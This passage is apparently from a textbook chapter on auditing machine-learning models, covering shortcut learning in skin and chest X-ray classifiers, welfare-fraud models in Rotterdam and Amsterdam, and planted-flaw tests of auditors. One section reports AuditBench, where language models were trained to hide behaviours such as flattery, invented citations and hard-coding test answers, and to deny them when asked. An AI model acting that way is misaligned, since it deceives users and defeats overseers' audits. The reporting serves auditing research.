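A heat map, a Shapley value or a list of influential training rows gives an auditor a suspicion. To confirm it, the auditor combines training records with experiments on the model and decides at each stage which result would show that the suspicion was wrong.

### A coloured chart in the corner

Suppose developers train a skin classifier on 2,000 photographs, half of benign moles and half of melanomas. Heat maps for several benign moles highlight an area near the edge of the picture, where the photographer had placed a coloured chart to calibrate the camera. A testable version of the vague claim that the classifier "looks at the chart" has two parts. The first is that adding a chart to a photograph lowers its melanoma score. The second, which can be false even if the first is true, is that the classifier learned this because charts and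 benign labels coincided in its training data.

| Step | What the auditor does | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Makes heat maps for many images, with and without charts | The same corner lights up when there is no chart |
| Claim | Writes down which way the score should move, and by how much | Nothing yet, but a claim that no result could contradict needs rewriting |
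| Records | Counts the charts under each label in the training data | Charts are equally common under both labels |
| Experiment | Adds charts to some images and removes them from others | A similar edit without a chart changes the score just as much |
| Correction | Breaks the link in the training data and retrains | The new classifier reacts to charts as strongly as the old one |
| Repeat | Makes new heat maps and tests on images from elsewhere | The corner still lights up, or melanomas with charts still get low scores |

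The auditor finds charts in 400 of the 1,000 benign images and none of the 1,000 malignant ones. A rule that labels images with a chart benign and all others malignant would get 400 benign and 1,000 malignant images right, or 70% of the total, without using any information about the skin. If 200 images of each class had a chart, the same rule would get 200 benign and 800 malignant images right, or 50%, and training on these images would not have favoured it. The classifier might still react to charts, perhaps because of earlier training on other images, but the auditor would have to drop the second part of the claim.

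The count shows that the classifier could have learned the shortcut, but not whether it did, and the test score does little to settle the question. Suppose the classifier labels every image with a chart benign and judges the rest by the lesion, with 80% accuracy. On images like the training set, it gets 880 benign and 800 malignant images right, or 84% overall. At a hospital that never uses charts, it scores 80%, a drop that could easily be attributed to different patients. At a hospital that puts a chart in every photograph, it misses every melanoma.

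To separate these possibilities, the auditor pastes a chart beside each of the 1,000 melanomas, and the classifier now misses the 800 it used to catch. The auditor also needs a control, such as a plain grey card of the same size in the same place. If the card causes as many misses, the classifier is reacting to any foreign object or to the loss of the skin underneath. The audit of five skin-cancer classifiers tested one suspicion experimentally by shifting the colours of whole images to test the effect of pinkness.

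An experiment on the finished model can't establish where its reaction to charts came from. Influence functions might rank the 400 photographs highly, but retraining is the more direct test. The developers could retrain after deleting the photographs, painting out the charts, or pasting charts onto 400 of the malignant images so that a chart no longer predicts the label. They should also retrain on the unchanged data to check whether the reaction weakens by chance.

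Lineage records help the auditor choose the correction. If all 400 photographs came from a single clinic that sent no melanomas, the clinic's lighting and camera also coincide with the benign label. Painting out the charts would leave both in place. The classifier might still use them to identify the clinic's photographs even if the new heat maps no longer highlighted the corner, and the auditor would discover this only from a test that included melanomas from that clinic.

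### Coloured patches in skin images

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) went through most of these steps with real images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a widely used public collection. Coloured calibration patches appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images they retrieved and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A classifier using only the patch would correctly classify 46% of the benign images and all the malignant ones, an average of 73% across the two classes. Earlier research on the archive had pointed them to the patches, so the study doesn't show that an explanation method would have found them.

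The researchers trained a standard image network on 80% of the images and kept the rest for testing. To remove a patch, they used a second network that fills holes in an image with plausible skin. To add a patch, they cut one out of a benign image and pasted it beside a malignant lesion. They then removed the patches from the training images and retrained the classifier.

| Test images | Original classifier correct | Retrained classifier correct |
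|---|---|---|
| Benign, with their patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch painted out | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Malignant, unchanged | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch added | 19.1% | 51.2% |

The original classifier correctly labeled 75% of all benign test images. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on images with patches but only slightly above 50% on the others.

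Adding patches did the most harm. The original classifier detected about 320 of 361 malignant lesions without patches and 69 with them. The researchers had excluded images in which the patch overlapped the lesion. To check whether the patches had simply covered something useful, they filled the same areas with artificial skin instead. The scores did not fall in the same way, so the patches themselves caused the drop.

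Another control was to paint over random areas of images without patches. Most scores barely changed, but a few fell sharply when the paint covered ruler markings. These markings are more common beside malignant lesions in this archive, so the model may also be using them as a shortcut.

After retraining, the classifier no longer needed patches to recognise benign images, so the coincidence in the training data explains that part of the behaviour. But adding a patch still changed its answer for a third of the malignant images, compared with 69.5% for the original classifier. Nauta and colleagues suggest that it reacted unpredictably to patches because it had never seen one. If so, pasting patches onto malignant training images might work better than erasing them, because the classifier would learn to ignore them, but the researchers didn't test this.

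The correction may also have introduced a weak new shortcut, because all the painted-out patches in the new training data were in benign images. Painting over a random area lowered the retrained classifier's detection rate for malignant lesions by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the original classifier. The larger drop is consistent with the retrained classifier treating artificial skin as a sign of a benign lesion. Nauta and colleagues found no strong bias of this kind, but they propose painting random areas of the training images if one appears.

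The table also shows that, even with the patches painted out, the retrained classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the benign images that had once had them, but only 58.6% of those that never did. Nauta and colleagues think that patches may occur more often in easy cases. The images that had patches may also share a source with its own camera and lighting, like the clinic in the invented example. Records of each image's source could help decide between these explanations, as could testing on images from outside the archive, a test the study did not include.

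### COVID-19 detectors and the marks of a hospital

In 2020, many research groups trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported excellent results. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model from the published descriptions. As in the original studies, the positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken largely from figures in scientific papers. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital.

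With a chart in 40% of one class, the chart rule reached 70%. Here every difference between the two sources coincided with the diagnosis, so a model could reach 100% by recognising the source. The researchers call this near worst-case confounding. Anyone who checked where the images came from could have predicted this problem before training.

The outside test supported this. The model's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Since 0.5 is chance, the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The researchers then trained on the Spanish images, expecting fewer problems because both classes came from one region. The AUC fell from 0.995 on familiar sources to 0.70 on the American ones. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at a different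 time. The X-ray beam entered from the front in 58.1% of the positive images but only 4.7% of the negative ones, so beam direction alone was a good predictor of the label.

A drop in performance at a new hospital has other possible causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to shortcuts, lost just as much performance. The two collections might also have defined a positive case differently, since figures in papers usually show visible disease, whereas a laboratory test can be positive when the lungs look normal. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

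To find out what the model had learned, they made heat maps. Some highlighted the lungs, and others the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between sources. A generator trained to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, and the reverse, changed the lungs, the same letters, and the image borders. The generator had learned the differences between the two sets of images, but the audited model might not have used all of them. The researchers therefore fed the altered images to the model, which usually gave them the opposite label.

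They then edited images by hand. In one pair, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The published scores are log odds, converted here to probabilities:

| Change | Probability of COVID-19 before | After | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | About 1 in a million | 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
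| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.7% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | About 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

These are large effects for details unrelated to the lungs, and the random patches rule out the editing as the cause. None of the changes would have reversed the diagnosis at a cut-off of 50%, which suggests that the model combined several marks of the source. Three edited images are too few to show how often the markers matter, whereas Nauta and colleagues could give a rate for 361 lesions.

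The missing step is the correction. Erasing the letters would have left the borders, posture and exposure, which also coincide with the label, and nobody can rebalance a class that comes from one source, so the remedy is new data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases. Janizek adds that changing the data had a sizeable effect on performance, while changing the network's design had little.

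*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for shortcuts in the datasets themselves. It used networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness, and checked whether that property alone could separate positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast each separated the cases in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A developer can run this check before training, but it covers only the properties someone thought to include.

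DeGrave and colleagues also warn against relying on tests at other hospitals. A network can recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the beam at any hospital. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a model that relies partly on sex will do well at both. So a good result at a new hospital is only weak evidence that the model has no shortcut, though a poor result is good evidence that it has one. The auditor should choose outside images in which the suspected feature and the label are not correlated.

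It can be hard to tell whether such a feature is a fault. In the Allen School (2021) account of the study, DeGrave gives the example of a model that predicts a higher risk of COVID-19 because a patient appears elderly. The association is real, but the prediction would mislead a doctor who expects it to be based on the lungs. DeGrave also thought that models of the kind audited were rarely or never used clinically, so the study documents a fault in published research rather than harm to patients.

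### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language and caseworkers' comments on appearance, and added up the results of 500 small decision trees. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries to obtain such systems. Rotterdam handed over the code and eventually the model. It refused to release the training data, but accidentally left real rows of it in the source code of a web page showing histograms.

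The journalists' method suits any model with named inputs. To test gender, they made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. The average change in score is the difference between two points on a partial dependence curve. They compared this change with the difference between the average scores of women and men in the original data. Women scored 0.01 higher on average, but changing only gender from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02, so the women's other characteristics had offset about half of the effect.

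Parents showed the opposite pattern. They were almost 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the full dataset, but when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share scoring high was 1.09 times the expected share. Most of the parents' overrepresentation therefore came from other inputs that go with having children, such as a past relationship. An auditor who looked only at group rates would have understated the role of gender and overstated the role of parenthood.

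Language had a much larger effect. Setting every language input to poor Dutch instead of good Dutch made people about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group. Inputs also reinforced one another, so the journalists built profiles that combined several. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 dependencies between inputs and changed the linked inputs together to avoid creating impossible people, such as someone with two children who isn't a parent. Some odd combinations probably remained, such as a person over 60 with a small child. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results.

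These experiments show that gender and language changed the scores, but not why, because the rows came without labels recording whether each person had broken the rules. Nobody outside the city could count how often women or people with poor Dutch had the "fraud" label, or retrain the model on corrected data. The journalists could only point to likely causes. Some people were in the training data because of anonymous tips or because the city had investigated a whole group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, yet age was the most important input and young people scored highest.

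How much this gap matters depends on the criterion. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights holds that selecting people as high-risk on the basis of language is indirect discrimination. Under that rule, an auditor only needs to show that language changes the score. Where that effect comes from matters for repairing the model, since dropping an input doesn't correct biased labels. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and that its own tests had found similar bias. It acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

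A later Lighthouse Reports investigation describes how Amsterdam, which had the labels, went through the remaining steps. The city's model used 15 inputs to pick out welfare applications for checking. In a trial without consequences for applicants, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training cases to weaken the link between nationality and the label. After it retrained the model, the gap nearly vanished on the trial data.

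The city then used the model on live applications from June to August 2023. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city shelved the project that November. Lighthouse Reports could not determine why the bias had reversed. Even on the old data, the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. After retraining, an auditor should repeat the tests for every group and use fresh cases, because a correction can seem to work on the data that revealed the bias and still fail on new applications.

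### Comparing many shortcut detectors

In all these cases, people chose the suspects by hand. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, offer software that runs more than 20 detection methods together and counts how many agree. It examines embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network condenses its inputs before making a prediction. The condition it looks for is

I(E; A | Y) > 0

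where E is the embedding, A a trait such as sex, and Y the diagnosis. I measures how much E reveals about A among people with the same diagnosis. The detectors estimate this in different ways. Some train a simple classifier to predict the trait from the embedding, while others look for clusters or compare error rates between groups.

The researchers tested 12 detectors on artificial embeddings containing a planted shortcut of known strength, measured as the distance between two groups in standard deviations. Three detectors raised an alarm every time, even when there was no shortcut, so an auditor who used one of these alone would have found a fault in every model. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms. That rule missed a weak shortcut of 0.2 standard deviations, which only five detectors flagged, but began to catch shortcuts at 0.5.

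Requiring alarms from seven of the 12 detectors is less demanding than it sounds, because the number of detectors matters less than how often they flag clean data. Three detectors always raised an alarm and four never did on the artificial data, so the verdict depended on the other five, four of which had to agree. With embeddings of 512 numbers, two of those five also flagged clean data every time.

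In embeddings of real chest X-rays from one US collection, six to eight of 13 detectors found the patient's sex. Excluding the three unreliable detectors, three to five of ten did. The simple classifiers found sex easily but missed race, which several other methods flagged. An auditor who relied on those classifiers could have wrongly concluded that the embeddings didn't encode race.

A trait found in an embedding, like one found in a language model's activations, is only a lead, as Cajas and colleagues acknowledge. A chest X-ray shows anatomy, so it is hard to keep every trace of the patient's sex out of its embedding. The auditor still has to change the feature and measure how the output changes. The software is more useful after a correction, when it can run the same detectors with the same thresholds on the old and new embeddings. This prevents anyone from choosing the most favorable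 test afterwards.

### A description that new behaviour can contradict

Audits also lose information between one investigation and the next. One auditor explains a refusal, another draws a heat map a year later, and nobody checks whether the two accounts fit together. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose keeping a single description of a model and revising it whenever the model contradicts it. They take the idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory has to fit everything observed and need not be true of what nobody can observe. The description has five parts:

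- a growing record of the model's inputs and outputs, with any extra measurements
- the type of readable rule that the description may use
- the procedures for building and revising it
- the current set of rules, which must agree with every recorded case
- documentation detailed enough for an outsider to check and maintain it

The current rules are a surrogate model held to a stricter standard. Under that standard, a surrogate of the bank's model could no longer omit the rule against one housing estate, because it would have to be revised after the first recorded refusal it failed to reproduce.

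The researchers built an example for a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes from seven measurements. For each case, they used LIME to pick the three measurements that mattered most. The rules are boxes, such as a range of shell lengths combined with a range of weights, and all cases in a box have the same predicted class. A new case triggers a revision if LIME picks a combination of measurements that no box uses yet, if the case falls outside every box, or if it falls in a box with the wrong class. In the last situation, the software removes the box and redistributes its cases. If two cases have identical values on the chosen measurements but different predictions, the software allows one more measurement, rebuilds everything and stores the conflicting case for inspection.

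After 4,177 cases and 187 revisions, the description had 20 boxes. Only two held a single case, so the rules summarised the network's behaviour compactly. Perfect agreement alone wouldn't show this, because software can usually achieve it by giving every awkward case its own box. If a high share of new cases keeps forcing revisions, the description is mostly a list of past decisions, and an auditor shouldn't expect it to hold for the next case.

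The boxes depend on LIME, whose choice of measurements can vary between runs. Using them to predict the model's answer to a new case also requires querying the model, because LIME has to explain the case before anyone can look up its box. Different sets of rules can fit the same record. Müller and colleagues accept this and do not present the rules as the network's real reasoning.

For the skin classifier, such a record might contain the rule that images with a chart are benign. One melanoma diagnosis in an image with a chart would contradict the rule, and the revision log would preserve both the old rule and the case that overturned it. The record would not show why the classifier had learned the rule, because it contains nothing about the training data, but an auditor could link the record to the lineage records through the model version. The framework assumes a fixed model, so retraining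 calls for a new description. Running the stored images through the corrected classifier would show which old rules still hold.

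## How well these audits find known faults

If an auditor finds no sign that the bank's model uses neighbourhood, either the model doesn't use it or the method missed it. The auditor can't tell which, because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults. In a planted-flaw test, researchers build known faults into some models, leave others alone, and give them all to an auditor who doesn't know where the faults are. They can then count how many of the faults the auditor finds and how many of the reported faults are real. They need the second count because an auditor could find every planted fault by reporting every possible one.

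### Planted errors in stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an auditor. Their data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. They used 25 facts about each patient, such as age and blood pressure, to train four kinds of model to predict death within six months, and the same four kinds to predict death or dependency. They made three copies of each of the eight clean models and planted one flaw in each copy, which gave 32 models in total, 8 clean and 24 flawed.

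The models' outputs are log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. Each flaw adds a function δ(x) to the output f(x) for patient x:

- **An under-predicted subgroup.** δ is −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. A predicted risk of 50% falls to 27%.
- **A reversed risk factor.** δ is −2 × [f(x) − f(x_ref)], where x_ref is the same patient with the factor at its reference value. If the factor used to raise the log-odds by 0.8, it now lowers them by 0.8.
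- **An implausible step.** δ is +1 or −1 for everyone above a cut-off, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, in separate sessions. It had one tool, which ran its code and returned the model's predictions. Its instructions were to write a formula that reproduces the model, list problems, and list relationships that a doctor would not expect. Before the first run, Liu and Yang set the rules that a program later used to judge the answers.

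GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. All three misses came from one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. That effect was the smallest of those reversed, averaging 0.29 in the clean model, while the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

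Liu and Yang wrote a script for comparison, and it found all 24 flaws. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have neither that knowledge nor such a list. But a bank that already knows which faults to look for could write such a script, and the script would be easier to check than a language model's reasoning.

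The language model also reported 1,132 other problems. For 43 of these, no established medical fact could settle whether the report was right. The program checked the other 1,089 against the model's average behaviour. A reported step or subgroup passed only if it shifted the log-odds by at least 0.25 in the stated direction, unless it matched the planted flaw.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
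|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed, but present on average at a smaller size | 412 | 38% |
| Failed, but true for at least 5% of patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed, and not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

The 60% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that the language model invented 60% of its reports. Nearly all the smaller effects were steps in models built from decision trees, whose outputs naturally change in steps. Their median size was 0.15, enough to raise a risk from 50% to 54%. However, Liu and Yang sorted the failures into these groups only after seeing the results. They also set no minimum size, so even a negligible step counts as present.

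The reports on clean models are a bigger problem for an auditor. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. It nearly always listed the planted flaw first when there was one, but in 11 of the runs on clean models, the first problem it listed was not in the model at all. Suppose 10 of 100 hospital models had a serious flaw of these kinds. At the rates in the study, GPT-6 Astra would report problems in about 79 of the 90 clean models and nearly all of the flawed ones, so only about one in nine of the models it flagged would have a serious flaw. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check every report by querying the model before a person reads it.

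An accurate description of a model can still be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and Liu and Yang tested these on patients who joined the trial after those in the training data. They counted a relationship as holding if, after adjusting for the other inputs, it had the stated direction and its 95% interval excluded zero. Of the 601, 68 (11%) held, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. An ordinary regression scan did better, at 28%, but it listed only its 101 strongest candidates. When both lists were first filtered on the training data, the rates were 33% and 30%. Many of the unexpected relationships were probably noise that the models had learned, so an auditor should not present them as medical discoveries.

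Liu and Yang also repeated the audit with white-box access to the two clean neural networks. The language model's formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' log-odds, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. In these six runs, seeing the weights added little to the description of the networks. Because both networks were small and clean, the runs do little to settle the dispute over how much access auditors need, and they do not show whether seeing the weights would help find a flaw. The formulas were also too long to read easily. Across all the models audited through queries, they had a median of 128 terms, three times as many as an analyst's slightly less accurate formula.

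The 96% applies to large flaws of the three kinds the prompt asked for: subgroups, wrong directions and steps. The prompt did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. The planted subgroups covered 6% to 13% of the training patients. The study doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would find a flaw that affects a smaller share of people, such as a bank's rule against a housing estate where 3% of its applicants live.

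### Hidden behaviours in language models

AuditBench is a harder test because the auditor doesn't know what kind of fault to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user. Others invent citations about AI safety, or subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour through either sample conversations or invented documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to reveal the behaviour when asked.

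The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the audited model and, in most versions of the test, use one other tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

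| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus user messages written by the audited model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers with a forced beginning | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the most successful version, a second language model writes many different text openings, and the audited model continues them instead of answering questions. Without the second model, text completion and the two tools below it in the table did no better than ordinary chat. The gain therefore came largely from trying many varied prompts, which the agent rarely did by itself.

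Tools that use the model's internal activations helped only with some models. Where the researchers had taught the behaviour through documents and used the weaker method of preventing disclosure, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Where they had used sample conversations, the rate hardly changed, and with the stronger method it fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. For the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model that has developed a fault by accident, so an auditor can't expect to match the 58.0%.

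Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent, partly because it often ignored them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted it from methods that would have worked. When it had summaries of Petri's conversations, it questioned the audited model only about a third as often, and many of those questions pursued ideas from the summaries. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

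The agent sometimes looked at the right evidence but failed to think of the right explanation. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competition problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another model becomes peppier as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

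The scoring was generous, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. On the other hand, a more capable agent might use the tools better. Human teams have taken similar tests, and in one that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four found a hidden objective. But a human team can't repeat a test once it knows the answer, whereas researchers can run an agent thousands of times.

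### Whether an explanation depends on the model

Other tests examine how faithful an explanation is, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes. A faithful explanation should at least change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests heat maps for this in two ways. The first test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it has memorised the labels, so that it can only guess on new images.

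Maps of plain gradients changed in both tests, as they should, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the network at all. An auditor could therefore get a convincing outline of a hip bone from a network that had learned nothing about fractures.

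Some methods gave mixed results, including one that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. With random weights, the signs in its maps became meaningless, but the object's outline remained visible because the image is part of the calculation. A basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives identical maps under certain conditions, so it can have the same problem. The auditors who found the source mark in the horse pictures avoided this problem by cutting out the mark and checking that the score fell.

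Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the model and still be useless for finding a particular fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults to see which ones heat maps reveal. They put every bird in a set of training images against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier could sort empty backgrounds into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, and the heat maps correctly gave weight to the background. In a second experiment, they mislabelled 10% of the training images. The map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a model trained with the correct label, so it did little to help an auditor find the error.

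They also asked 54 people to act as testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. With two of the three kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third kind, the median was 3 for both models. The testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

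These experiments don't cover the common case in which the auditor has no idea what to suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on models trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the planted signal, the researchers added the signal to other images and checked that the model usually changed its answer to the associated class. They then tested heat maps, lists of influential training images, and a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names.

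In a study with 200 people, none of these methods helped participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only the method based on named concepts helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. Heat maps also sometimes pointed to a planted signal in models that did not use it. It is therefore an important limit of the stroke study that the three kinds of flaw were announced, because a method that can confirm a suspected flaw may be of little use for finding an unsuspected one.

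All these experiments involve accidental faults and honest developers. Whoever controls a model can also make its explanations mislead.

### Disagreement, and a score meant to settle it

An auditor who tries several explanation methods often gets conflicting answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Sometimes the differing answers are all correct because the methods measure different things. For example, one Shapley calculation may compare an applicant with a neighbour, while another compares the applicant with the whole population. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would make audit reports more consistent, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

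A more direct approach is to measure the quality of each explanation. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combine two measurements into a trust score. Robustness measures how little the explanation changes when someone adds small random changes to the input. Fidelity is meant to show whether the features that the explanation ranks highest really affect the model. The software replaces the top k features with their averages and calculates

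F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top k features)| / |f(x)|

The researchers tried this on 30 cases from a dataset of 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar. If removing the top features doesn't change the prediction, the fraction in the formula is 0 and the fidelity F is 1. The researchers interpret a fidelity near 1 the opposite way, as a sign that removing those features noticeably changes the prediction.

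This reverses at least one comparison between LIME and SHAP. Removing LIME's top three features changed a neural network's prediction by 1.6%, for a fidelity of 0.984. Removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1%, for a fidelity of 0.839. SHAP's features therefore mattered about ten times as much to the prediction, but LIME got the higher trust score, 0.812 compared with 0.729. If fidelity were the size of the change instead, averaged in the same way, SHAP would score higher, 0.47 compared with 0.43.

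The robustness score can also mislead. For some cases, SHAP gave every input of a gradient-boosted tree model an importance of zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the software added the same tiny number to each input's importance, which turned an empty explanation into one that gives all inputs equal credit. Two empty explanations then look identical and count as perfectly stable. This combination of model and method had the highest robustness of the original models, 0.978. The study does provide a useful warning that a model can have a high area under the ROC curve, here 0.992, and still get empty explanations.

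An auditor can get a clearer result by comparing how much the model's output changes when the three top-ranked features are removed with how much it changes when many random sets of three are removed. If removing the top three changes the output no more than removing random features does, the auditor has learned nothing from the ranking about what the model uses.

### What Shapley shares cannot guarantee

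Some limits apply however carefully the auditor calculates an explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. First, the shares they assign to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's share depends only on that input's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

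A model that uses only debt shows the difficulty. Suppose the applicant owes €24,000 and the auditor compares them with someone who owes €5,000. The first property forces the share of debt to equal the difference between these two people's scores, whatever the model does at other levels of debt. Here are the scores from three such models:

| Model | €5,000 (comparison) | €22,000 | €24,000 (applicant) | €26,000 | Share of debt |
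|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

Debt has the same share under A and B, but paying off €2,000 lowers the applicant's score under A and raises it under B. A and C behave identically around €24,000, yet debt's share is zero under C, so an auditor would be wrong to take the zero to mean that debt doesn't matter.

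Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such examples exist for any case and any two kinds of behaviour near it, provided that the family of possible models is flexible enough. Neural networks usually are. Suppose an auditor uses the share to decide which of two behaviours a model has, for example whether more debt raises or lowers the score. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising the first behaviour when the model has it, and specificity the chance of recognising the second. If both refer to the least favourable model, then

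specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and meets this limit exactly, so the share comes with no guarantee of doing better.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real training might rarely produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used explanation methods to predict whether a small increase in an input feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to the feature would affect the output at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

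A Shapley share of 0.5 correctly describes how the applicant's score differs from the comparison score, so the results don't show that Shapley shares are wrong. But applicants and auditors often want to know something else, such as what would happen if the applicant paid off €2,000 of debt, and the share doesn't show that. The auditor can find out by changing the debt and querying the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many queries this takes. Suppose that changing an input by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and that the output never changes faster than L per unit of input. With n random queries, the chance of detecting the effect is

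1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows very quickly when several inputs have to change together. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, about 20,000 queries give a chance of just over 90%.

Shares can also fail for much simpler functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result that requires only one group of correlated features, and recommends crediting groups instead. In the two-input model of the refused loan, debt and postcode would together receive the full 0.7, which avoids arbitrarily splitting the 0.3 that arises only when both occur. But an auditor whose criterion is about postcode would still have to change the postcode and see what happens.

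### Two objections to explaining black boxes

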